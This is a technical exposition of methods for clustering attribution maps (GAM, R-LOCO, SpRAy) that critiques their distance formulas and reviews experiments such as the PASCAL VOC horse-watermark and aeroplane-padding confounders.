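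Ibrahim and colleagues give each round a complexity of $O(N(N-K)^2)$ for $N$ maps, but the two steps they describe should need only about $N^2$ look-ups once the distance matrix is in memory. A later release of the software, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gam*, adds BanditPAM, a faster form of K-medoids that estimates the totals from random samples of the distances.

To choose $K$, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the *silhouette score*. For one map, let $u$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $v$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The map's score is

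$$s = \frac{v-u}{\max(u,v)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the map is well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means that it is on the border between clusters, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The analyst tries several values of $K$, averages the scores over all the maps for each, and keeps the $K$ with the highest average. The score needs at least two clusters, so this method cannot select $K = 1$, even for a model that treats every input alike.

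For each cluster, the output includes the medoid, the number of inputs and a list of those inputs. SP-LIME's selection lacked this information. The README of Capital One's released software, *GAM (Global Attribution Mapping)*, gives a toy example with two clusters. One has 90 inputs and a medoid in which height has a share of 0.6. The other has 10 inputs and a medoid in which weight has a share of 0.9.

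### What the printed formulas measure

The product $a_i b_i$ is a strange choice of weight. If a feature has a large share in one map and a tiny share in the other, the product is tiny, so the formula largely ignores the feature on which the two maps differ most. A few small cases show how much this matters. The distances below come from putting two-feature maps into the printed formulas, not from Ibrahim and colleagues, and the Euclidean distance is included for comparison.

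| Map $a$ | Map $b$ | Weighted Kendall | Weighted Spearman | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0.07) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.003 | 0.113 | 1.24 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.062 | 0.500 | 0.03 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0025 | 0.490 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The Kendall distance between the maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is about twenty times larger than the distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95), even though the first two maps are nearly identical and the other two describe opposite kinds of prediction. Any noise in the attribution method could turn one of the nearly identical maps into the other. For two features, the distance between maps that disagree about the order is $a_1 a_2 b_1 b_2$. This approaches its maximum of 1/16 when both maps are almost tied, and it falls towards zero as either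 map becomes one-sided. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have distance zero under both formulas.

The last case also occurs with many features, because most scores in a LIME map are usually zero. If two such maps share no feature with a nonzero score, every product $a_i b_i$ is zero, so both distances are zero, and two predictions that use entirely different features would count as identical.

Capital One's *Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) and neural networks* explains the Kendall distance with a model that diagnoses flu. If fever matters a lot for one patient and little for another, the distance between their explanations is supposed to grow, but the printed formula makes it shrink. Suppose the attribution shares for fever and cough are (0.6, 0.4) for one patient and (0.4, 0.6) for another. The formula gives a distance of 0.058. If the second patient's shares change to (0.1, 0.9), the distance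 falls to 0.022.

With three features, the formulas can put a map in the wrong cluster. Suppose an applicant's map is (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) for income, debt and age, and the two medoids are (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.04, 0.95). The applicant belongs with the first medoid, which is nearly the same map, but the Kendall distance to it is 0.051, while the distance to the second, dominated by age, is only 0.001. The Spearman distances are 0.45 and 0.21, so the second medoid is again closer. This happens most easily when two leading features are nearly tied, because a tiny change can then swap their ranks and add a large penalty to the distance.

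The table also shows that neither distance is a *metric*, although Ibrahim and colleagues state that both are. A metric must satisfy the *triangle inequality*, which means that a detour through a third map can never be shorter than the direct route. The direct Kendall distance from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) is 0.062, but the detour through (0.99, 0.01) has length 0.0025, with 0 for the first leg and 0.0025 for the second. Under Spearman, the same detour is only slightly shorter than the direct route (0.490 against 0.500), but a route through both (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) has length 0.02.

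Ibrahim and colleagues base their claim on a 2012 paper by Paul Lee and Philip Yu, which uses a different kind of weight. In *Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data Using the R Package rankdist*, Qian and Yu (2019) reproduce its formula, in which one central ranking sets the weights for every comparison. They list four properties of the formula, including symmetry but not the triangle inequality. In *An R package for analyzing and modeling ranking data*, Lee and Yu (2013) also omit the triangle inequality from their list of the usual properties of a distance.

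Piek and Petrov (2024), in *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, prove that the weighted Kendall distance satisfies the triangle inequality if each pair of features has the same weight in every comparison, and that it is a metric on rankings if all those weights are also positive. If two rankings put a pair of features in opposite orders, any third ranking must disagree with exactly one of them about that pair, so the pair adds the same amount to the detour through the third ranking as to the direct distance. In GAM, the amounts differ because the weights come from the two maps being compared, and a one-sided map such as (0.99, 0.01) makes both legs of the detour short.

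Spearman's rho squared violates the triangle inequality even without weights. The rankings (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are at distance 6, but each is at distance 2 from (2, 1, 3). Lee and Yu's slides for *Mixtures of Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data* describe the measure as "A distance but not a metric".

K-medoids runs on any table of distances, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality, though faster algorithms that use the inequality to skip some distances do. A bigger problem is that two maps with little in common can be a small distance apart. Fixing the weights, for instance at each feature's average share over the whole dataset, would restore the triangle inequality for the Kendall distance and stop maps with no shared features from counting as identical. But a rank distance with fixed weights still can't distinguish (0.51, 0.49) from (0.99, 0.01), because both rank the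 same feature first.

All of this concerns the printed formulas, and the package's code may differ from them. The example in Capital One's README uses the Spearman option but gives no formula, so it doesn't show whether the code uses the same product weights. Running the pairs in the table through the package would be a quick way to check, and is probably worth doing before relying on its clusters.

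### The synthetic test

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested GAM on data where they knew which feature determined each example's class. Each example has two features, A and B, and belongs to class 1 or class 2. In one group, the class depends only on A, which is between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 1 and 2 for class 2, while B is random between 0 and 2. In the other group, the class depends only on B, which is between 3 and 4 for class 1 and between 4 and 5 for class 2, while A is random between 3 and 5. They trained a network with one hidden layer of four units on 10,000 examples, and it reached 99% accuracy. They then ran GAM on LIME maps for 2,000 test examples.

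The silhouette score was highest for two clusters. One had 953 members and a medoid of 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. The other had 1,047 members and a medoid of 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. When A was the informative feature in 75% of cases, the clusters had 1,436 and 564 members, or 72% and 28%, and the medoids were (0.94, 0.06) and (0.13, 0.87). In both versions, the sizes and medoids were close to those expected from the design.

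But this test is very easy, because two features have only two possible rankings. Two maps that rank the same feature first are at distance zero under either formula, whatever their scores, so the two clusters record only which feature ranks first. Checking whether A's score is larger than B's would produce the same split.

The medoids do not carry much information here either. Every member of a cluster is at distance zero from the others, so any of them could be the medoid. The procedure returned (0.93, 0.07), but a map of (0.51, 0.49) would have qualified equally well if the cluster contained one. The choice of $K$ is not very informative either. With two clusters, each map is at distance zero from its own cluster and at a positive distance from the other, so the silhouette score is 1, the maximum. A third cluster would have to split maps that are at distance zero from each other, which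 lowers the score.

A threshold of 2.5 on feature A would also separate the two groups perfectly without any attribution maps, because both features lie between 0 and 2 in one group and between 3 and 5 in the other. Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues compare cluster sizes with group sizes, but they do not report how many examples ended up in the right cluster. Equal numbers of errors in the two directions would leave the sizes unchanged.

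The test examines whether the attribution method ranks the right feature first, and LIME mostly did. In an appendix, Ibrahim and colleagues repeat the balanced experiment with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both measure contributions against a baseline input, and both did much worse. With Integrated Gradients, the clusters had 610 and 1,390 members. If the test set held about 1,000 examples of each kind, at least 390 maps were in the wrong cluster. The cluster sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline, and for DeepLIFT so did the feature importances. Changing LIME's main setting, the width of the neighbourhood it samples, made only a slight difference.

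The baseline was hard to choose because the data has no natural zero. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for an input on which the network's output was neutral, to within 0.005. But the output is neutral all along the border between the two classes, which runs through both groups, near A = 1 in one and near B = 4 in the other. Many possible baselines therefore meet this criterion. A baseline inside one group is also far from every input in the other group, in both features, and Integrated Gradients has to divide up the whole change in output along the path between them. That probably explains part of the instability, though Ibrahim and colleagues do not trace the cause.

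The 610/1,390 result would be hard to detect on real data. Its medoids look as clean as LIME's, with 89% of the importance on A in one cluster and 99% on B in the other. The silhouette score would again be 1, because it measures only how well the clusters are separated. Ibrahim and colleagues present these runs as evidence that GAM works with any attribution method. GAM does accept any method, but changing the method moved hundreds of inputs from one cluster to the other on the same network and data.

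### Mushrooms, irises and people

For a harder case, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network to tell poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones using 23 features, such as odour, habitat and spore print colour. The network was about 99% accurate on held-out mushrooms. They applied GAM with the Spearman distance to 1,000 of these mushrooms and obtained three clusters for each of three attribution methods.

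With DeepLIFT, spore-print colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest, but on average 8 of the top 10 features were the same in all three clusters. With Integrated Gradients, 7 of the top 10 were the same. The clearest difference there was in population (whether the mushrooms grow alone, scattered or in clusters), which ranked among the top five features for 74% of the samples and lower for the others. Ibrahim and colleagues take the overlap as a good sign, because the clusters are consistent in which features matter. It could equally mean that the network treats most mushrooms in much the same way, and that the three clusters are parts of one continuous distribution.

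They also compared the medoids with the feature importances of XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees. About 7 of the top 10 features matched. Two random lists of 10 out of 23 features would share 4.3 on average, so the agreement is better than chance, but not overwhelmingly so. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that two equally accurate models can rely on different combinations of features, so there was no reason to expect a perfect match. A more basic limitation is that XGBoost gives one ranking for the whole dataset. Agreement with it supports the attributions, but doesn't show that dividing the mushrooms into three groups was right, because one average over all the maps might have matched just as well.

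The iris dataset contains petal and sepal measurements for three species of flower. Clustering LIME attribution maps from a network with 90% accuracy by Kendall distance gave a clear peak in the silhouette score at three clusters, with 0.95 compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. Each cluster corresponded to one predicted species, with a single exception, and repeated runs moved only a few maps near the border between two clusters. This is better evidence than the two-feature test, because four features allow 24 rankings. But the analyst could have obtained almost the same groups by sorting the flowers by predicted species.

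The medoids also explained each group, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked these explanations against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For the species *virginica*, both ranked petal width first and petal length second. For *setosa*, the linear model gave petal length its largest weight, 1.66, while the medoid gave it a share of only 0.03. Ibrahim and colleagues note this exception. It might reflect a real difference between the two models or an error in the attributions, and the comparison can't show which.

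They also ran two studies with people, using data on applications for home-equity credit. In the first, they trained a network on seven useful features and three columns of random noise, removed all the column names, and showed 55 crowdworkers a bar chart of GAM's explanation. When asked to remove the three least important features, the respondents chose the noise columns in 94% of cases. This shows that the attributions gave the noise low scores and that people could identify the shortest bars. It does not test the clusters, since a chart of average scores would have served the same purpose.

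In the second, more relevant study, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 55 credit-modelling practitioners explanations from GAM and SP-LIME and asked which would more intuitively help them improve the model. The answers divided almost equally among GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. So the practitioners did not clearly value what GAM adds, but the question was about intuition, and none of them had to find or fix a real fault. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the samples in both studies as relatively small.

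### R-LOCO: clustering by loss of accuracy

R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), a more recent method for tabular data proposed by Amoukou and Brunel, clusters attributions that measure how much worse the prediction becomes without a feature. Most attribution methods instead measure how a feature changes the model's output.

The analyst trains one model, $f$, on all the features, and then a separate model $f_{-j}$ with each feature $j$ left out. For an input $x$ with the true outcome $y$, the importance of feature $j$ is

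$$\Delta_j(x,y) = V(f(x),y) - V(f_{-j}(x),y),$$

where $V$ is a score for the quality of a prediction. For numerical outcomes it can be $1-(y-f(x))^2/\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcome. Say the variance is 1 and the true outcome is 3. If the full model predicts 2.9 and the model without income predicts 2.5, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so income has an importance of 0.24 for this input.

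Each input has a list of importances, one per feature, and R-LOCO clusters the inputs by these lists. Any clustering algorithm works, but the default is Affinity Propagation, which determines the number of clusters automatically. R-LOCO explains every input in a cluster with the mean importance of each feature across that cluster, whereas GAM uses the cluster's medoid.

The procedure needs only a table of inputs and outputs, not access to the original model. This is convenient, but the scores may not reflect what that model relies on. If two columns carry the same information, dropping either one does not hurt performance, because the retrained model uses the other. Both then score near zero, even if the original model relies heavily on one of them. A table with 50 features also requires training 51 models.

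To explain a new input, R-LOCO has to assign it to a cluster. The printed rule sums the distances from the input to every member of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest total. Taken literally, this rule favours small clusters. For example, it would pick a cluster of 10 inputs at an average distance of 5 (total 50) over a cluster of 100 inputs at an average distance of 1 (total 100). Using the average distance would avoid this.

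Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models whose rules they knew. The simplest is the one from their criticism of LIME, where the sign of $X_6$ decides whether the output is $X_1 + X_2$ or $X_3 + X_4$. The second has non-linear terms and one switching feature. The third multiplies pairs of features and has two switching features, which give four combinations. For each input, they measured the share of the active rule's features, excluding switching features, that appeared among R-LOCO's top features. The table shows the average share over 50 runs.

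| Method | One switch, linear | One switch, non-linear | Two switches, products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global importance list, no clusters | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

*Local Shapley values* (SHAP) are attributions that average the effect of learning a feature's value over all sets of other known features. On the linear model, they did worse than a single list for the whole dataset.

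The simplest model also shows why it helps to cluster importances instead of raw inputs. All six features are random numbers from −1 to 1, so the inputs alone give no basis for splitting on $X_6$ rather than any other feature. The importances, however, differ greatly between the two rules. On average, inputs under the first rule have an importance of 1/3 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0 for $X_3$ and $X_4$, and under the second rule these values are swapped. When Amoukou and Brunel fitted a decision tree to describe the clusters of importances, its first split was on the sign of $X_6$.

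The advantage nearly disappears with two switches, where clustering importances gives 67% and clustering raw inputs gives 65%. Using the true groups gives 94%, so most of the loss comes from the clustering step.

R-LOCO can score high on this test without finding the right number of rules. In another comparison, Amoukou and Brunel used K-means and set the number of clusters by hand. On the non-linear model, which has two rules, 2 clusters scored 92% and 20 clusters scored 96%. Their theory predicts this, because the importances are correct as long as each cluster stays within the region where one rule applies, even if that region is split into ten clusters. This robustness is useful for explaining individual predictions, but someone who wanted a short summary of the model would have to read 20 clusters to learn about two rules.

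Amoukou and Brunel also describe a case where the method fails. The model is $f = X_2 \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(X_1)$, so it outputs $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ when it is negative. Each feature's average contribution is zero, and both features' importances equal $X_2^2$ under either rule. Squaring removes the sign, so no clustering algorithm can separate the two rules. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences $f - f_{-j}$ to each list, which they say makes the rules easy to distinguish.

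Keeping signs doesn't help in this example. Both signed differences equal $f$, so the longer list is $(f^2, f^2, f, f)$, which depends only on the model's output. The inputs $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -0.5$ and $X_1 = -1$, $X_2 = 0.5$ both have an output of −0.5, so their lists are identical even though they fall under different rules. Such pairs are unavoidable because $X_2$ must take both signs for its average to be zero. Keeping signs can still help with other models, but here the clustering would need more information, such as the value of $X_1$.

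Amoukou and Brunel also trained XGBoost models on two real datasets, one on diabetes and one on California house prices. They set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how far the model's performance fell. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO beat all the alternatives. On the housing data, it was best at finding the top three features, but a rival method that looks for regions where different explanations agree was slightly better on the rest.

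One of the alternatives, a close relative of GAM, clustered SHAP values with the same algorithm as R-LOCO and used each cluster's average as the explanation. On the diabetes data, this did no better than the unclustered SHAP values. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP values do not contain enough information to identify the regions in which the model behaves differently. The test favours their own method, since it measures loss of performance, which R-LOCO estimates and SHAP does not. Averaging within clusters also discards detail about individual inputs, so matching plain SHAP is not a bad result for a summary. Still, clustering maps from one of the most widely used attribution methods did not improve accuracy on this data.

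## Spectral clustering of heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is the best-known method for clustering heatmaps of images. It links each heatmap to the few others it most resembles, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The analyst doesn't need to suspect a particular problem in advance. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, where Lapuschkin worked, argues that this is an advantage over methods that measure a model's response to a chosen feature, which can only find problems that somebody thought to look for.

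### From heatmaps to a graph

The analyst usually takes one class at a time, such as all the test photographs of horses, and computes an LRP map of the "horse" score for each photograph. Clustering maps from several classes together could simply separate the classes, much as GAM's clusters of irises matched the predicted species.

The next step divides each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and sums the values in each cell, so every heatmap becomes a list of 400 numbers regardless of the photograph's shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the same qualitative results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50.

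The program then builds a *graph*, a network of points and links, in which each point is a heatmap. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every map by Euclidean distance and sets $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ is among the neighbours of map $j$ or the other way round, and $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. The "or" is needed because one map can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. For example, an unusual map still has $k$ nearest neighbours, but each of them may have $k$ other maps closer to it.

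Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours to $k = \log(n)$ for $n$ heatmaps, so 300 maps get about six neighbours each. They took this rule from *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), which suggests it as a first approximation for large graphs. The rule has some theoretical support, because if the data form one connected cloud, a $k$ of this order keeps the graph connected as the sample grows without limit. That result gives little guidance for 300 photographs. Von Luxburg warns that the results of clustering can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built, and that none of the usual rules of thumb has a firm theoretical basis.

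The choice of $k$ also limits how small a fully separate group can be. With $k = 6$, each map is linked to the six other maps nearest to it, so a group of six or fewer must have links to the rest of the graph. If a confounder appears in five of the 300 photographs, its heatmaps cannot form a separate group, however distinctive they are.

### What the eigenvalues measure

Let $W$ be the table of links $w_{ij}$, and $D$ a table with the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *graph Laplacian* is $L = D - W$. Its use becomes clear when we give each heatmap $i$ a number $f_i$, because then

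$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{links } i\text{–}j} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The sum is small if linked maps have similar numbers. An *eigenvector* of $L$ is a list $f$ that satisfies $Lf = \lambda f$, and $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. For an eigenvector of unit length, the sum equals $\lambda$. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, we can assign 1 to every map in one piece and 0 to every map in the other. Linked maps then have the same number, so the sum is zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

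Take six heatmaps. Maps 1, 2 and 3 have their relevance in the bottom left corner, and maps 4, 5 and 6 have it in the centre. Since $\log(6)$ is about 1.8, each map gets two neighbours, and the graph is two separate triangles. The Laplacian of one triangle is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. The whole graph therefore has eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The two zeros stand for the two pieces, and the jump from 0 to 3 that follows is the *eigengap*.

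Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose that map 3 is a little closer to map 4 than to map 2, so its two nearest neighbours are now maps 1 and 4. Map 2 still has map 3 among its own neighbours, so that link stays, and the graph gains a link between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56. Only one of them is zero, because the graph is now in one piece. But the gap after the second eigenvalue is 2.56, much larger than the 0.44 before it, and it still indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to

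$$(1,\; 1,\; 0.56,\; -0.56,\; -1,\; -1),$$

so the signs alone show which triangle each map belongs to.

Adding links between the triangles weakens this signal. If each map in one triangle is linked to a different map in the other, the eigenvalues are 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5. The gap after the second eigenvalue is now only 1, smaller than the gap of 2 before it. Von Luxburg describes the same behaviour with samples from four bell curves. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is clear when the curves are well separated, and it disappears once they overlap so much that even a person looking at the histogram could not tell how many there are.

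Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, $L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It adjusts for the number of links at each point, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images. In the linked example, its eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, and the largest gap is again after the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their settings as the ones the tutorial recommends, but von Luxburg prefers a different normalisation, $I - D^{-1}W$. The discrepancy is probably harmless. Both versions have the same eigenvalues, and so the same eigengap. Von Luxburg's main worry about $L_{\text{sym}}$ concerns points with very few links, and every map in SpRAy's graph has at least $k$ links.

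### Why the clusters need not be round

After the analyst chooses the number of clusters $m$, the program takes the eigenvectors for the $m$ smallest eigenvalues. Each heatmap has one entry in each eigenvector, and these $m$ entries become its new coordinates, called the *spectral embedding*. An ordinary clustering algorithm such as K-means then groups the heatmaps by these coordinates.

K-means could also run on the heatmaps directly, but it assigns each map to the nearest average, which produces only convex clusters, those without bends or hollows. It would split a crescent-shaped cluster if another group lay in the crescent's hollow. Spectral clustering follows the links instead, so two maps can be far apart and still share a cluster if enough intermediate maps connect them. Von Luxburg gives half-moons and intertwined spirals as examples of shapes that spectral clustering can handle.

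Heatmaps of an object that appears at different positions in the picture can form a chain of close neighbours. Suppose the relevance covers three adjacent pixels in a row, with a score of 1/3 on each. Shifting this patch by one pixel gives a Euclidean distance of 0.47 from the original, and shifting it by two gives 0.67. From three pixels onwards, the patches no longer overlap and the distance stays at 0.82. A patch at the far left doesn't overlap with one at the far right, but if the dataset contains the positions in between, the neighbour graph connects the two through them. The graph therefore partly compensates for the weakness of Euclidean distance with shifted patterns.

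A long chain of maps can have a very small second Laplacian eigenvalue even though there is no natural place to cut it. For example, ten maps linked in a single line have the eigenvalues 0, 0.10, 0.38, 0.82 and so on. A low second eigenvalue is therefore a reason to look at a class more closely, but a clear jump after it is better evidence of separate groups.

Delzer and Bender note that Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain why they chose spectral clustering, and suggest the reason may be that it can find non-convex clusters. Later descriptions treat spectral clustering as optional. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reduces SpRAy to three operations (explain each input, normalise the explanations, cluster them) and allows any attribution method in place of LRP. Two papers that report using SpRAy may therefore have used different attribution methods and clustering algorithms.

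### Drawing the clusters with t-SNE

People cannot look at 400 dimensions, so SpRAy has an optional last step that draws each heatmap as a point on a plane. It uses *t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding* (t-SNE), which tries to keep neighbours together. For each map $i$, t-SNE turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other maps into probabilities,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{h \neq i} \exp(-d_{ih}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

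so that close maps get high values. A setting called the *perplexity* fixes each width $\sigma_i$ and works roughly as the number of neighbours that count. Lapuschkin and colleagues set it to 7. The program defines similar probabilities for the points on the plane, using a curve with a longer tail, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any t-SNE picture with well-separated clusters could have come from data with almost no separation. This is because adding the same constant to all the squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in t-SNE's formula by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the groups are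 barely separated, but the t-SNE picture stays the same.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside an ordinary cluster. This is a problem for an auditor, because a single very odd heatmap may be the one worth seeing.

SpRAy's pictures need further caution because Lapuschkin and colleagues computed them from the same graph as the clusters. They set the distance between two maps to $1/(w_{ij} + \varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon$, which is about 1 for linked maps and very large for all others. The picture and the cluster labels agreed closely, as one would expect when both depend on the same links. That agreement is not independent evidence that the clusters are real. (In a later version of SpRAy, Anders and colleagues apply t-SNE to the spectral embedding instead.)

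### Two classifiers that were equally good at horses

The main demonstration of SpRAy uses PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One was a *Fisher vector* model, an older design that computes statistics of many small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

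The Fisher vector model and the network performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true horse photographs above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. This was unusual, because the network was far ahead on many other classes, such as sheep, where it scored 74.04% against 49.58%.

The heatmaps gave very different results. For the Fisher vector model, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. For the network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected cloud. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the Fisher vector heatmaps into four clusters:

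| Where the relevance lay | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Horse and rider | Mostly legitimate |
| Source tag, in portrait photographs | Confounder |
| Source tag, in landscape photographs | Confounder |
| Wooden hurdles and other riding equipment | Context |

The source tag is a copyright watermark at the bottom of the picture, often in the left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test data have one, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The benchmark had been widely used for years before anyone reported this.

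*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the watermark before SpRAy, based on looking at heatmaps of the same two models. Even the average heatmap for the horse class showed a hot bottom left corner. The horse photographs therefore tested SpRAy on a case with a known answer, and it passed. SpRAy added the grouping, which picked out the affected photographs and separated the hurdles as another recurring pattern.

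To explain why the two models differed, Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the design of the Fisher vector model, which computes separate statistics for the whole image, three strips and four quarters. The linear classifier can therefore give a large weight to whatever appears in the bottom left quarter. The training set was also small, but the network had already been trained on many more animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, and could use what it had learned there.

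### Removing the watermark and pasting it onto a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector model had classified correctly, and the model no longer detected a horse. The same kind of edit hardly changed the network's output. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector model had correctly classified as not containing a horse, and the model detected one.

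These individual examples show that the watermark can decide a prediction, but not how often it does. A comparison over the test set gives some indication of the frequency. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the watermark than in those without it, while the watermark made little difference to the network.

Both models did better on photographs with hurdles, but this comparison alone doesn't show that both rely on the hurdles. They could instead be responding to the tall, narrow outline of a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump. The network's heatmaps put the relevance on the horse and the rider's knees and left out the hurdle, whereas the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the hurdle. This plausibly suggests that only the Fisher vector model relies on hurdles, but the evidence is weaker than for the watermark because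 it depends on the heatmaps being right. The equivalent test would be to paint out the hurdles.

### Four clusters, but not four strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues count two of the four clusters as separate strategies, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, but the model is responding to the same watermark in both. The resizing probably caused the split. A watermark 150 pixels wide covers 6 of the 20 columns when the photograph is 500 pixels wide and 8 when it is 375 pixels wide, so Euclidean distance treats the two versions as different patterns.

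Someone repairing the model would have one problem to fix here. The number of clusters depends on both the model and how the analyst aligns the maps, as it did with the brain scans of Tinauer and colleagues.

The number of clusters also depends on how one reads the eigenvalues. There were gaps after both the third and the fourth, so three clusters would also have been defensible. In the t-SNE plot, only the two watermark groups were clearly separate from the main cloud, so the fourth, less certain cluster was probably the hurdles.

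Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to networks playing Atari video games, treating each moment of a game as one input. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, heatmaps from early in the game formed a different cluster from those near the end, when the network had dug a tunnel and was bouncing the ball above the wall. In *Video Pinball*, one cluster covered the phase in which the network steered the ball towards a switch at the top right. A later tactic, moving the ball up and down through a switch on the left, produced two clusters, one with the ball high and one with it low, just as a change of position had split the watermark strategy in two.

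### The aeroplane borders

The padding problem is stronger evidence for SpRAy, because nobody knew about it beforehand. It also affected the neural network, which had seemed the more sensible of the two models. Spectral clustering of the network's aeroplane heatmaps gave large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

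The network accepts only square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels, filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels, and cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 256 by 192 and needs 32 extra rows above and 32 below. After the crop, about 17 remain on each side, together about 15% of the input. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, these rows are smooth blue sky.

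To test whether the network used the borders, the researchers made the photographs square in other ways and measured the change in the "aeroplane" score. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On photographs of aeroplanes, all of these gave a lower average score than repeating the border pixels. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least. In two sample photographs, sky blue raised the score slightly.

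Photographs without aeroplanes provide better evidence than the effect of noise alone, since a band of random pixels might disrupt a network for many reasons. Borders of a suitable constant colour made the network's "aeroplane" score for these photographs comparatively high, while mirroring, cropping and noise reduced it. The effect of constant borders was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which have padding at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait ones, which have it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where relevance was concentrated at the top and bottom.

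The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves and used the border only as an additional cue. The manual inspection may have missed this cue because a faint band along the edge is easy to dismiss next to a bright aeroplane in the middle.

The eigenvalues did not reveal every fault. The Fisher vector model recognised aeroplanes partly by plain, uniform background in the upper half of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the t-SNE plot, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues. The same model recognised almost all boats by the water around them and treated the boats themselves as evidence against the class. Its boat heatmaps formed one main group with one or two weakly connected smaller ones. If a model makes the same mistake on every image of a class, the heatmaps may all be alike, leaving no gap between the eigenvalues. An ordinary average heatmap is then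 more useful, and for the boats it showed relevance at the bottom of the image, where the water usually is.

### Clustering the photographs instead

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried to find the watermark by clustering the photographs directly, without heatmaps, using the same graph method. The horse photographs formed a single connected cloud, with the largest gap after the first eigenvalue. Within that cloud, the algorithm grouped pictures with similar colours and composition, and no group corresponded to the watermark.

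The watermark is too small to have much effect on the distance between two photographs. If two photographs on a 20 by 20 grid differ only by a watermark that changes the brightness of 4 cells by 0.5, the Euclidean distance between them is 1. If both have the watermark but their backgrounds differ by 0.2 in every cell, the distance is 4. In the heatmaps, the watermark can affect the distance more than the background does, because a watermark that covers 1% of the photograph may receive most of the relevance.

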